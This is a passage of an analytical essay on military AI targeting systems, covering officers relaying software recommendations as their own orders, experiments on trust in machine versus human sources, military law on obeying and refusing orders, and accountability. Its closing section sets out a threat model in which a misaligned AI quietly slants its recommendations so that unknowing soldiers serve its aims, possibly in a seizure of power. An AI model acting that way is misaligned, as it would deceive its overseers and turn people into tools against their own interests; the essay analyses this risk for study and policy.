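| System, relayed without review | 18 (2%) | 30 (30%) | 48 (4.8%) |

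If the major relays everything, wrong orders fall by more than half. Crews who go by the major's old record now trust the orders slightly less than they should, on average, so the record is still a usable guide, though only by luck. But a battery firing into the town receives three times as many wrong orders as before, even though the major's overall results have improved. The major may once have hesitated over difficult buildings or told the battery to wait for another look, but relayed orders need not come with that hesitation. If the fighting moves into the town, the error rate will climb towards 30 per cent, and the major will sound no different to the crew.

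An officer who is less accurate than the system can still reduce errors by reviewing its recommendations. If the major catches half of the system's 48 errors and rejects 5 per cent of its sound recommendations, about 2.6 per cent of the approved targets are wrong, compared with 4.8 per cent without review. To do this, the major needs to know where the system tends to fail. A major who replaced the system's answers with his or her own would raise the error rate to 10 per cent.

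Some philosophers think a speaker can even pass on knowledge by relaying a good source without judging its content. In Jennifer Lackey's example, a creationist teacher teaches human evolution from reliable textbooks without believing it. Lackey argues that the pupils come to know it although the teacher does not. Others deny that anyone can learn something from a speaker who does not know it. If Lackey is right, an order may rest on good grounds even when the officer has not judged the target. But the crew then depend on how well the system performs on targets like this one, just as the pupils depend on the textbook.

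The major may have learned how often the system is wrong by comparing its flags with what troops later found in the buildings, much as officers learn which scouts exaggerate and which analysts are careful. The crew would then have a fair reason to trust the relayed orders for the kinds of target on which the major has seen results. If nobody inspects the buildings after a strike, the major cannot learn the system's error rate, and the crew's trust in the major cannot make up for that.

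## Whether subordinates would check an order more closely if they knew a machine proposed it

When an officer relays a software recommendation as their own order, omitting the source matters only if subordinates would act differently knowing it. If a gun crew would fire just as readily at a target marked "proposed by software", leaving out the label does not reduce scrutiny. The crew might even check less with the label if they think computers are more reliable than officers.

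No published experiment appears to have tested whether soldiers check a superior's order more closely when they know a machine proposed it. The nearest evidence concerns people who approve strikes, take advice from software, or learn that a colleague used AI.

### Approving strikes on a machine's word or a person's

In *Black Box Warfare*, Shandler, Gross and Shereshevsky (2026) rebuilt the interface and functions of a real targeting system and tested how it affected decisions. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), describes two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Participants assessed intelligence from either AI or human analysts about simulated targets, according to the University of Haifa's project description, *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. "Traditional" Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*.

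Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was especially clear when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage (harm to civilians and their property). *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) reports that the gap disappeared once participants received more detailed information, and that there was no evidence of automation bias. The abstract is slightly more cautious, stating only that the extra detail reduced the aversion to the system. Even in a sample this large, a gap of a few percentage points could go undetected.

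Shereshevsky's result counts against the common view that soldiers defer to machines. He complains that legal and ethical scholars have repeated this view, mostly without evidence from targeting, until it risks becoming conventional wisdom. He also stresses that his result comes from a single study with clear limitations.

Different circumstances may explain why this result doesn't match the reports that Israeli officers approved names from Lavender in about 20 seconds. The officers said the army had released them from checking the evidence, whereas the participants in the experiment were there to make up their own minds. The officers also said they were to treat Lavender's output as if a human had made the decision. If people hesitate more over a machine's recommendation than over a colleague's, following that instruction meant ignoring the fact that would have made them hesitate.

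The same result also suggests that people are somewhat less cautious about a machine's recommendation when it carries a person's name. In the gun-battery example, the analyst's name replaced the system's on the target list before the major saw it. Like the participants, the major then had to decide whether to approve a strike, and could say no without disobeying anyone. The experiments therefore fairly directly support the idea that a major who sees a human analyst's name is more willing to approve a strike than one who sees that the software made the assessment.

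The experiments give much weaker support for any claim about the gun crew. The participants approved strikes and did not receive orders, so applying the result to the crew means assuming that the hesitation would persist under a duty to obey. It also means assuming that the hesitation would persist after the major endorsed the recommendation, because the experiments compared information from a machine with information from people and did not test a machine's recommendation that an officer had adopted.

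The finding about detail suggests that participants relied on the source most when they had little else to judge by. The crew have less to judge by than anyone else in the sequence, so knowing that software chose the target could affect them strongly. But they see only a bearing and an elevation, so they could do little about any doubts except question the major or refuse to fire.

### Studies in which the source mattered less

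The West Point cadets changed their answers about equally often after AI and human advice. With about 1,040 trials for each kind of adviser, the true difference could be about two percentage points in either direction, or a little more because each cadet completed several trials. Kahn and colleagues also report an overall rate of 14 per cent for the same cadets, more than twice the rate they give for either adviser, so the comparison between advisers is more reliable than either adviser's rate.

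The cadets' opinions would have predicted a larger difference. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, by a margin of 6.9 percentage points, while the public agreed by a margin of 26.6. The cadets were also more worried than the public about AI's dangers. Yet in the task they gave an algorithm about as much weight as a human analyst. Asking gunners whether they would check a machine's target more closely would therefore be a poor way to predict their behavior.

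The results may differ because the cadets could see the aircraft for themselves, which would fit the Israeli finding that more information about a target closes the gap. But in the harder rounds the cadets could not always check the advice. The stakes may explain more, since the Israeli participants were most wary of the system when civilians were likely to die, and the aircraft task involved no similar choice.

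#### The Australian Army's simulation

In August and September 2024, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues tested 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy (*Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*). Each trainee played a gunner in a shelter who used a remotely controlled weapon to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainees watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and either clicked to shoot the person who appeared or let the clip finish. Their orders allowed them to fire only if they positively identified hostile intent.

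In one set of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin carrying a rifle or a camera. In the other, a stranger carrying a gun or a phone walked past a friendly soldier. Some clips had boxes and labels imitating the output of object-recognition software, and the labels were correct in some of these and wrong in others. The remaining clips had no boxes or labels.

The labels made no statistically significant difference to whether the trainees decided correctly, but the study was too small to rule out a useful or harmful effect. For the sharper footage of the cabin, the best estimate of correct labels' effect was zero, but the margin of error runs from cutting the odds of a correct decision by about a third to raising them by about half.

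The second set of clips could not have shown much improvement, because the trainees were right about 95 per cent of the time. The cabin clips left plenty of room for improvement. If the published coefficients come from an ordinary logistic model, trainees watching the sharper footage were right about 93 per cent of the time when the stranger had a rifle but only 29 per cent when the stranger had a camera, which means they shot most of the people carrying cameras. Correct labels did not detectably help.

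Dobos and colleagues had warned the trainees that the labels could be wrong, and they suggest that this may have led some to ignore the labels. They also suggest that people prefer what they see for themselves to information from an unfamiliar device. Both explanations are plausible, but neither suggests that the trainees were checking carefully. A careful gunner would have looked again at the object in the stranger's hands when the label read "camera".

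The study did not compare the software's labels with a human spotter's reports, so it cannot show whether the source of the information mattered. It suggests that soldiers who can see a target directly may pay little attention to a machine, but a gun crew several miles away cannot see the target.

Dobos and colleagues also discuss moral buffering, the idea that people rely on a machine partly to spread the blame if something goes wrong. The Israeli participants were especially reluctant to rely on the system when many civilians might die. If moral buffering strongly influenced targeting, they should have been most willing to rely on it then.

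#### Advice from a robot

Experiments with robots suggest that people may trust a machine too much even when deciding whether to kill. In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024) asked participants in a simulation to tell enemy combatants from civilians under uncertainty, with advice from a humanlike robot. In the first of two experiments, it made no difference whether the robot was physically present or appeared on a screen.

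The robot still only gave advice, so a participant who ignored it disobeyed no one. That participant is more like the analyst reading the system's flag than the crew receiving the order. Even an experiment in which a robot gave commands would not test the crew's situation, because the gun crew take their orders from a major. They may be willing to obey the major but not a machine, and the major's name keeps them from noticing that both have given the same instruction.

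### What happens to trust when people disclose AI use

Research on office work and teaching comes closer to the major's position because it examines how people regard someone who admits using AI. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, ran 13 experiments covering supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts and others. Participants consistently had less trust in people who disclosed using AI than in people who did not.

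Ober (2025), in *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows*, reports some results from the experiments, which involved more than 5,000 participants. Students' trust in a professor fell by 16 per cent when they learned the professor had used AI for grading. Investors trusted firms 18 per cent less when the firms' advertisements disclosed AI use, and clients trusted graphic designers 20 per cent less.

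Trust still fell when the person said that a human had reviewed the AI's output. A major who properly checked the system's proposal and told the crew so would deserve nearly as much trust as one who had reviewed a human analyst's equally accurate work, but might not get it.

Trust fell further when somebody else revealed the use of AI than when the user disclosed it. So the major would probably lose more trust if a gunner learned about the software from a clerk a month after the strike than if the major mentioned it at the start. Disclosure still reduced trust when people already knew about the AI, and when rules required them to be told.

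Schilke and Reimann found that the penalty went beyond algorithm aversion. They attribute it to doubts about legitimacy, meaning whether someone is doing the work in a proper and acceptable way. Their follow-up, *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), divides these doubts into three. People may think that using AI is not the normal way to do the job, that the user is making too little effort, or that the result does not reflect the user's own judgment. A content analysis of written interviews found all three concerns, and an experiment with written scenarios supported the idea that they help explain the loss of trust.

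Only some of these doubts would help a gun crew. The worry about judgment would, because the crew rely on the major to have judged the target, and whether the major did so affects how likely the building is to be a clinic. Low effort matters if it means nobody opened the file. But distrusting an order merely because using software is unusual wouldn't help, since that has no bearing on who is in the building.

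If the penalty depends partly on AI use seeming abnormal, it should shrink in an army where everyone uses AI. Ober reports that the penalty for disclosure may fade as the technology spreads, but the evidence so far is mixed. EGADE's *I Use AI at Work — Should I Disclose It?*, Schilke and Reimann's own summary, reports that the penalty was smaller among people who liked technology or thought AI accurate, but that general familiarity with AI and frequent use of it did not reduce the effect. So even as Maven accounts spread, soldiers may still care that their major relied on Maven.

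The participants in these experiments included students, legal analysts and hiring managers, who could all withhold trust at no risk to themselves. A gunner who trusts the major 20 per cent less may still fire at the same moment as before.

### More checking or only less trust

According to earlier research that Schilke and Reimann cite, people monitor each other more and discount each other's guidance when trust falls. If a crew is ordered to fire on a building, closer monitoring may reveal that the building is a clinic, while discounting the order makes the crew less willing to fire whether it is a clinic or a command post.

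Prajod, Cools and colleagues (2026), in *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?*, measured checking directly, though among newspaper readers. They gave 40 people short news articles produced with differing amounts of AI help. After each article, readers could spend a token to see its source. The researchers let them believe that tokens were scarce, so that checking seemed to use up a limited supply.

| | No disclosure | One line about AI | Detailed disclosure |
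|---|---|---|---|
| Articles whose source readers checked | 31% | 42% | 46% |
| Trust in the news outlet, out of 15 | 9.9 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| Sessions after which readers would subscribe | 50% | 44% | 28% |

Readers who saw one line about AI checked more sources without reporting less trust in the outlet. This is the most encouraging result for anyone who hopes that disclosing the machine's role would improve scrutiny, because it suggests that people can check what they are given more closely without rejecting it.

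The evidence is thin, however. Everyone read the articles without disclosures first, so some of the later increase could have come from practice with the tokens. In interviews, four people said they had used a token to see how the system worked, and eight said they used one because it was the last article. Interest in the topic was a more common reason than trust. Checking meant only looking at the source's headline and logo, which is far easier than verifying a target.

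Six of the 40 participants said they had not noticed or read the disclosure in at least one session, although the researchers had told them to read it. Prajod and colleagues excluded these six, so the table describes only the other 34. A crew preparing to fire at 05:40 would probably miss such a disclosure more often than participants in a quiet laboratory.

Detailed disclosures made newspaper readers less willing to subscribe, whereas more detail made the Israeli military personnel less averse to the targeting system. The readers learned more about what AI had done to the article, while the military personnel learned more about the target. Telling a crew why the software flagged the building would give them something to assess, while a long explanation of how it works might only make them uneasy.

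#### Why fewer approvals need not mean better decisions

Suppose a major relays 1,000 target recommendations without review and 100 of them are wrong. The major's subordinates learn that software proposed them all. They catch 90 per cent of the errors among the targets they check and never reject a sound one.

| Reaction to learning the origin | Orders stopped | Wrong orders carried out | Share of orders carried out that are wrong |
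|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 100 | 10% |
| Refuse one in five at random | 200 | 80 | 10% |
| Check one in five at random | 18 | 82 | 8.4% |
| Check the 200 most doubtful, which include 60 of the wrong ones | 54 | 46 | 4.9% |

Refusing at random stops the most orders, but the remaining orders are no more accurate, as with the major's random rejections in the earlier example. Checking the doubtful targets stops only 54 orders but removes more than half of the errors. If an experiment counted only approvals, random refusal would show by far the largest effect, even though it is the reaction that least distinguishes good orders from bad ones.

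The lower approval of machine-supplied targets in *Black Box Warfare* therefore does not by itself show that the participants would have made better decisions. Their extra reluctance over strikes with high collateral damage is sensible in one respect, since a mistake would kill more people. But a high expected death toll does not make the software more likely to have misidentified the building.

People can also prefer a human source when its content is no better. In a study by Shekar and colleagues, quoted in Glessmer (2025), participants rated AI's medical answers as equal to or better than doctors' answers, yet placed more trust in answers attributed to doctors. Answers attributed to a doctor with AI assistance gained no significant advantage. This looks like aversion to the AI label. But Shekar and colleagues also warn in their title that people overtrust AI's medical advice despite its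 low accuracy, so some extra caution about AI might still have helped those participants.

Rejecting good advice in war can also get people killed. When the system has correctly found an enemy gun that is about to shell an infantry company, soldiers may die if a battery hesitates because a machine found the gun.

Shereshevsky's wider argument gives a reason to doubt that every refusal of a correctly identified target is a mistake. The laws of war permit attacks on lawful targets but do not require them, and commanders often hold back for moral or practical reasons. He imagines a human-led process that finds 100 lawful targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day, or more than 18,000 a year. He worries that so many targets could greatly increase destruction without anyone breaking the law. If people are slower to approve targets they know a machine proposed, their reluctance may limit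 the destruction somewhat, and presenting each target under a human's name could remove that limit. But an army that wants fewer strikes can set stricter limits on civilian harm for all of them, whereas distrust of software would also spare targets the army should hit.

### How an experiment could test relayed orders

The existing results could shift in either direction for subordinates. Their duty to obey and the major's endorsement should weaken the effect of learning about the software, while their lack of other information should strengthen it. The most plausible guess is that some would ask a question they would not otherwise ask, and very few would refuse the order. Even a question could matter, since it can expose a missing review.

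A useful experiment would give soldiers orders from an officer in their own chain of command during an exercise. The first group would see only the officer's name. The other three would also learn that software had proposed the target. The second group would be told nothing more, the third that the officer had then reviewed the evidence, and the fourth that nobody had reviewed it. Comparing the second and third groups would show whether soldiers care about the software itself or about the missing review. If the third group were as suspicious as the fourth, their reaction would be mostly aversion to the software.

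Some of the orders would need to contain an error that the soldiers could discover, such as a target marked as a clinic on their own map. The researchers would record questions, checks and refusals separately, for both sound and wrong orders. They would also need soldiers with different amounts of information, since a drone operator who can see the building may react differently from a gunner who cannot.

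The sample would not need to be unusually large. If 5 per cent of soldiers question an order under the officer's name alone and 10 per cent do so when they know that software proposed it, about 435 soldiers in each group would give an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Four groups of that size would need 1,740 people, fewer than the 2,015 who took part in the Israeli experiments. Making the orders feel real would be harder, because soldiers who know that the shells are imaginary have less reason to question the target.

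## Who answers for the order, and when a subordinate may refuse it

A gunner who learns that software proposed a target, and who doubts it, must still decide whether to fire. Refusing a lawful order is a crime in the US armed forces, but having been ordered to fire is not always a defense for a soldier who unlawfully kills civilians. The gunner may have only minutes to decide which risk is greater, whereas a military judge would review the order months later and could consult the target file.

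### The duty to obey

The main American rules are in the Manual for Courts-Martial, which governs military trials. The Orders Project's *A Sourcebook for Advising Military Personnel* (2025) reprints the relevant parts for lawyers. An order to perform a military duty "may be inferred to be lawful", and a subordinate who disobeys it does so at their own peril. The inference does not cover a patently illegal order, such as an order to commit a crime. Conscience, religion and personal philosophy do not excuse disobeying a lawful order, so a gunner could not use a principled objection to AI in war as a defence.

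The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a superior commissioned officer is five years' confinement and a dishonourable discharge, or death in time of war. A soldier who obeys an unlawful order has a defence unless the soldier knew it was unlawful or "a person of ordinary sense and understanding" would have known. Lieutenant William Calley said he was following orders when he killed villagers at My Lai in Vietnam, but his defence failed under that test.

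The rules therefore give a soldier who doubts an order a reason to obey it. A court-martial can convict a soldier who refuses a lawful order, however sincere the doubt, while a soldier who obeys an unlawful order that looked ordinary will usually go free.

### Orders a soldier must refuse

The Pentagon's Law of War Manual requires members of the armed forces to refuse clearly illegal orders to violate the law of war. Its examples are firing on the shipwrecked and killing defenceless people who have surrendered and are under effective control. The duty has less force when the subordinate is not competent to judge whether an order breaks the rule. Subordinates don't have to screen orders for doubtful points of law, and may presume an order is lawful unless they have specific knowledge that it isn't.

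American military law punishes disobedience to lawful orders but contains no offence of failing to disobey an unlawful one, according to the legal publication Lawfare. Prosecutors enforce the duty to disobey unlawful orders indirectly, by charging the soldier with the crime the order led to.

Under Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, an order excuses a crime only if the person was legally obliged to obey it, the person did not know it was unlawful, and it was not manifestly unlawful. Orders to commit genocide or crimes against humanity always count as manifestly unlawful. *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court* gives the article's full text. The United States is not a member of the court, but its own test is similar.

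The court first discussed Article 33 in its judgment on Al Hassan, who had served the Islamist group that ruled Timbuktu. The judges held that the defence covers people who commit a crime but not those who assist or contribute to one. In Articles of War's *Al Hassan Symposium*, the lawyer Fin-Jasper Langmack objects that soldiers ordered to assist face the same dilemma, and may find it harder to judge the order because they are further from the crime. On the judges' reading, a soldier who delivered shells could not plead superior orders, though the gunner who fired them could. Prosecutors would still have to prove that the soldier had the state of mind the crime requires.

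All these tests work best when the wrong is visible in the order itself. A subordinate can recognize that an order to shoot prisoners is criminal without seeing any intelligence. But an order to fire on a misidentified target gives no sign of the mistake. The duty to refuse therefore gives very little protection against the errors that a targeting system is most likely to make.

The crew's usual protection in court is their mistake about the facts. Vallini (2026), in *Guidance orders, coercive orders*, distinguishes orders that guide a subordinate into a crime from those that coerce one, and treats mistakes of fact, mistakes of law and duress as the main ways in which orders can excuse a subordinate. A crew that shells a clinic because they trust the major's judgment has been guided into error. The officer's endorsement makes the strike more likely and also makes the crew's mistake easier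 to excuse.

### What a soldier may ask before obeying

Willful disobedience means intentional defiance of authority, so asking a question is not disobedience in itself. But asking takes time, and soldiers must comply immediately unless the order states or implies that they may wait.

An order given at 05:10 to fire at 05:40 leaves some time to question it. According to cases that The Orders Project reprints from an Army legal handbook, a soldier who announces an intention to disobey a future order has not yet disobeyed it. But if the order requires preparation, the soldier must begin preparing at once. The crew could load and aim the guns while someone telephones the major to ask who identified the building and when anyone last looked at it. If the order is "fire now", even a short question may look like refusal.

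None of these rules requires the major to explain. An explanation could also leave the crew worse off legally. If the major admits that nobody checked the target, the crew have specific knowledge that weakens the presumption that the order was lawful, and a court might later ask why they fired. A soldier who thinks only about legal risk may prefer not to know. An army that wants its soldiers to ask would have to make clear that asking will not count against them, whatever the answer.

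### Whether machine origin is a ground for refusal

The simplest argument against letting a subordinate refuse an order because a machine recommended it is that an order's lawfulness depends on what it requires and who has the authority to give it. An American court will presume an order lawful if it has a valid military purpose, is clear, specific and narrowly drawn, and respects the recipient's legal rights. An order to shell an enemy command post can meet these conditions whether a captain, a prisoner or a computer first suggested the target.

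American military courts have examined where orders came from to decide whose order a soldier disobeyed. In 1953 the Court of Military Appeals held that prosecutors had wrongly named a captain as the officer disobeyed, because he had merely transmitted a general's order. In 1961 it reached the opposite result for a major who passed on a colonel's order, because the major had added a requirement of his own and had "thrown the weight of his rank" behind the order, in the sense the handbook describes.

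The 2009 case *United States v. Ranney* is closer to automation. A military base automatically revoked driving privileges after arrests for drunk driving, without the knowledge or involvement of the officer responsible for traffic. The court held that ignoring the revocation was not willful disobedience of that officer, although it could still support a conviction for failing to obey another lawful order. The maximum confinement for that lesser offense is six months, compared with five years for willfully disobeying a superior officer in peacetime. A later ruling overturned *Ranney* on other grounds.

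No published ruling appears to apply these cases to AI. By analogy, a major who reads a recommendation and orders the strike has made the order his or her own, even if the review was poor. If software sent orders under the major's name without the major's involvement, a soldier who ignored one might have a defence to the more serious charge, but would still not have a general right to refuse.

The best reply comes from the law of targeting, where Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that its objectives are not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer who signs a list without reading it may therefore be breaking the law in how he or she decides on each strike, even with the authority to order it.

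This reply shows that an officer must make sure of the target, but not that the officer must do all the checking personally. Article 57 refers to "those who plan or decide", and commanders have always relied on staffs. The same duty applies to a target proposed by a careless captain. A missing check makes the order legally doubtful, and the machine's involvement is only evidence that a check may be missing.

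An officer can usually verify what a building is, for instance by ordering a new image, even if nobody can explain how the system reached its conclusion. Verification can be harder when a system infers from someone's communications and contacts that he is a militant, because there may be little independent evidence to look at. Andersin (2025), in *The Use of the ‘Lavender’ in Gaza and the Law of Targeting*, concludes that commanders need better technical knowledge of these systems and enough time to verify the targets they generate.

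| What the crew learn before firing | Their likely legal position |
|---|---|
| Software proposed the target | No ground for refusal, but a good reason to ask who checked it |
| Nobody checked the target, although there was time | An arguable ground, which a judge might reject |
| Their own map marks the building as a clinic | They should report it, and hold fire if it becomes apparent that the target is not military |
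| The major knows that it is a working clinic with no military use and orders the attack anyway | They must refuse |

The crew's duty to hold fire in the third case also comes from Article 57, which requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack once it becomes apparent that the objective is not military. This duty applies regardless of who or what chose the target.

An order to attack can also be lawful even when the crew is right that the building is not a military target. If the major took every feasible precaution and reasonably believed that the clinic was a command post, the attack may be a lawful mistake. A gunner who refused on a correct hunch could then face trial for disobeying a lawful order.

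### What the officer answers for

"Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so the duty to verify varies with the time available. A missile defence officer with ten seconds may have only the display to consult, while a planner who lists a building as a target a week before a strike has time to order a new image of it.

Command responsibility is a separate rule, and it is narrower than its name suggests. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a commander answers for crimes by forces under effective control if the commander knew or should have known about the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Software cannot commit a crime, and a crew that makes an honest mistake about a building may not have committed one either. In that case, no subordinate has committed a crime for which the major could answer as a commander.

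The major can still be directly responsible for giving the order. But the war crime of attacking civilians generally requires intent, so a careless mistake is not enough. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia also accepted recklessness, which could matter for officers who quickly approve names from a list they know to be about 10 per cent wrong. Prosecutors could argue that such officers knowingly accepted a serious risk of killing civilians. The officers could reply that they knew the list's error rate but had no reason to doubt any particular name. That reply is weak if they could have checked the name and chose not to.

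American law also punishes carelessness as dereliction of duty. An officer who negligently fails to perform a duty, and so causes a death, faces up to 18 months' confinement. If that were the most serious charge, a major who negligently approved a deadly attack on a clinic would face less than a third of the maximum sentence for a gunner who willfully disobeyed a lawful order in peacetime. The major could also plead ineptitude, because someone who tries hard but does the job badly is not guilty of dereliction. That defence would be easier to make if the army had never trained its officers to question the software.

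### Whether Directive 3000.09 covers these systems

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09, 2023) sets policy for autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. It also requires senior officials to review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

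Rosen and Anderson-Samways conclude that the directive does not cover decision-support systems, which is true of most of them. But the directive's definition of a semi-autonomous weapon includes weapon systems that identify possible targets, cue them to an operator or rank selected targets, as long as an operator chooses what to engage. A target-ranking function built into an air defence battery can therefore fall under the directive, while the same function in a separate planning system like Maven does not. Coverage depends on how the military packages the software, even though a wrong target is equally dangerous in either system.

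When the Pentagon issued the current version of the directive in January 2023, a senior official called it "not a major policy change", Breaking Defense reported. On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a paper from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The deadline passed in early September, but the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours an update over a complete rewrite, while people disagree about what "autonomous weapon" means.

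CSIS argues that officials still apply the directive to drones and munitions, even though the software directing them may soon make the lethal decision. It proposes a definition that would cover any agent, including software, that selects and engages targets without further human intervention. That definition would still exclude software whose every recommendation needs an officer's approval, because such software does not act without human intervention, even if the officer approves everything unread. CSIS also writes that the directive should cover any agent whose actions can lead to a kill. That wording might cover decision support, but it is much broader than the definition CSIS proposes.

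It would be better to judge these systems by what human review consists of in practice. The Pentagon could require testing and senior approval for any system whose recommendations lead to strikes, and both could cover the time, evidence and staff that reviewers will have. This would slow adoption, and officials would have to decide how directly a system must contribute to a strike for the rule to apply, since a weather forecast can also lead to one.

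Nguyen and Horowitz explain in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* that the June memorandum also places accountability for AI use within the military chain of command, not with outside regulators. This settles who is supposed to answer for an order, but it does not ensure that person had any real control over its content.

### Blaming the person and blaming the machine

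*Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes one way blame is misplaced after an accident. A person who had only limited control over what a system did takes the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

An analyst who has only seconds to review each target could end up in this position. After a bad strike, the file would show the analyst's approval, and an inquiry might stop there. The people who set the pace and left out the evidence would be harder to identify. Hawley's defence of the Patriot crews, who had fought as the Army trained them to, is a reason for an inquiry to look beyond the analyst.

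The philosophers Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham describe roughly the reverse in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (2019). People launder their agency when they act through a technology and let it prevent others from demanding an account of the results. One of their examples is the evaluation of schoolteachers by algorithm. An administrator who chose the algorithm and decided how much its scores would count could tell a dismissed teacher that the score settled the matter.

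A general who ordered officers to accept a system's list and then told an inquiry that the algorithm had picked the wrong man would be laundering agency. The general had control and conceals it by blaming the software, while the analyst in the crumple zone had little control and is blamed anyway. Both can happen after the same strike. If the general blames the software in public and the army then disciplines the analyst for approving its output, nobody has to explain why the analyst had so little time.

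An officer who relays an AI recommendation as an order lends the machine his or her own authority. At first this is the opposite of laundering responsibility through the machine, but it can lead to either kind of misplaced blame if a strike goes wrong. An officer who had no means of checking the target may become the crumple zone, taking the blame for an error he or she could not have caught. An officer who could have checked may blame the software. Investigators can tell the two cases apart by finding out what the officer could have seen, changed or refused before the strike, rather than by how readily the officer accepts blame afterwards.

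### Experiments on people who pass on orders

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks whenever he answered a question wrongly. The man was an actor and received no shocks. In one variation, the participant only assisted while a second person, also working for Milgram, pressed the switch. Wesley Kilham and Leon Mann (1974) tested Australian students either as transmitters, who passed on the experimenter's orders, or as executants, who carried them out.

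| Experiment and role | Share who continued to the highest shock |
|---|---|
| Milgram: participant gives the shocks | 26 of 40 (65%) |
| Milgram: participant assists while someone else gives them | 37 of 40 (92.5%) |
| Kilham and Mann: executants | 28% |
| Kilham and Mann: transmitters | 54% |

In Kilham and Mann's experiment, people were much more willing to take part in harm when somebody else would carry it out. Among men, 68 per cent of those who passed on the orders obeyed, compared with 40 per cent of those who carried them out. Among women, the figures were 40 and 16 per cent. This result is more relevant to officers than Milgram's, because his assistants did not pass on any orders.

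These figures do not mean that adding a transmitter makes harm more likely overall. If the two roles were independent, an order that needed both people's cooperation would be carried out about 15 per cent of the time (0.54 × 0.28), less often than an order given to an executant alone. But each participant worked with an accomplice who always complied, so the experiment could not show how two real participants would affect each other, for instance whether each would leave it to the other to object.

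In another of Milgram's variations, the experimenter left the room before saying which shock levels to use, and a supposed fellow participant suggested raising the shock after each mistake. Only 4 of 20 participants went to the maximum shock, compared with 26 of 40 when the experimenter gave essentially the same instruction. Subordinates may likewise be more willing to follow a machine's recommendation when an officer gives it as an order.

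In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary* (2022), Emilie Caspar and colleagues studied how responsible people feel when they give or relay orders. Participants decided whether to have a real, mildly painful shock given to another person in exchange for money. Brain scans showed less activity in regions linked to empathy when participants gave or relayed the order than when they delivered the shock themselves, with no difference between commanders and intermediaries. In a second study, the two roles also did not differ in sense of agency, the feeling of having caused an outcome. Whether a human or a robot carried out the order made no difference either.

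So the person who makes the decision may feel as detached from its results as someone who only passes it on. That is discouraging for any policy that relies on the approving officer to feel responsible for each strike. But a brain scan does not measure how carefully someone examines evidence, and a surgeon can be both emotionally detached and very careful.

These findings may not hold for trained officers. Most participants were civilians doing something unfamiliar for an hour or so, and some of Milgram's doubted that the shocks were real. Officers train for years to give orders that may kill, and they answer for those orders afterwards. Caspar and colleagues (2020) studied the Belgian military and found a weaker sense of agency among junior cadets and privates than among senior officer cadets. This fits the idea that training in responsibility strengthens the sense of agency, but the study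 compared different people at one time, and those who stayed to become senior cadets may have differed from the start.

The transmitters also faced an experimenter who told them to continue, whereas an officer can usually reject a machine's recommendation without disobeying anyone. The transmitters' results apply best to an officer whose headquarters insists on following the system, as the Israeli officers said theirs did. An officer free to refuse is more like Caspar's commanders. Nobody appears to have tested whether such an officer checks a target less carefully when a crew, rather than the officer, will fire the gun.

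## The argument that a misaligned AI could act through unknowing soldiers

In the Gaza and Iran cases, nobody has shown that the software did anything worse than make mistakes or repeat old ones. A misaligned AI would be a different problem, because it would pursue aims its operators did not intend and would not accept. If it had no weapons of its own, it would need people to act for it, and many soldiers follow orders without being told the reasons.

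The argument that such a system could use them has five premises:

1. Seizing power by force requires many people to cooperate.
2. Many of them would refuse if they knew that a machine was directing them.
3. Officers often adopt a system's recommendations without evaluating them.
4. The people who carry out the resulting orders cannot see where the content came from.
5. A misaligned system could favour its own aims in what it recommends without its officers noticing.

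The conclusion is that soldiers could serve a machine's aims without knowing it.

The last three premises are enough for that conclusion. If a system slants a recommendation, an officer signs it without reading it, and the crew cannot tell where it came from, then the crew is serving the system's aims, even if the matter is small. The premises about cooperation and refusal connect this to a seizure of power. Someone can therefore accept the argument as applied to a single bad order but reject it as applied to a coup.

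### Refusal as an obstacle to seizing power

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes two ways a government's dependence on human soldiers, police and spies restrains it. The government cannot do too much harm to the people its forces come from, because those forces might overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Units and individuals can also refuse particular orders. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, similarly argues that autocracies have needed humans to carry out their orders, and that humans often have limits to how inhumane they will be. He fears a future with too few "fingers on the button".

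These writers mostly expect AI to remove the obstacle by replacing the soldiers. So does Tom Davidson, who wrote the report *AI-enabled coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. In an interview on episode 46 of the podcast AXRP (2025), he said that American military personnel are loyal to the Constitution and expect their colleagues to be loyal too, so a president would struggle to get their help with a coup. But he said current law might allow the government to program military robots to obey the president. In the five-premise argument, the soldiers remain and can still refuse, but they do not know the fact that would make them refuse.

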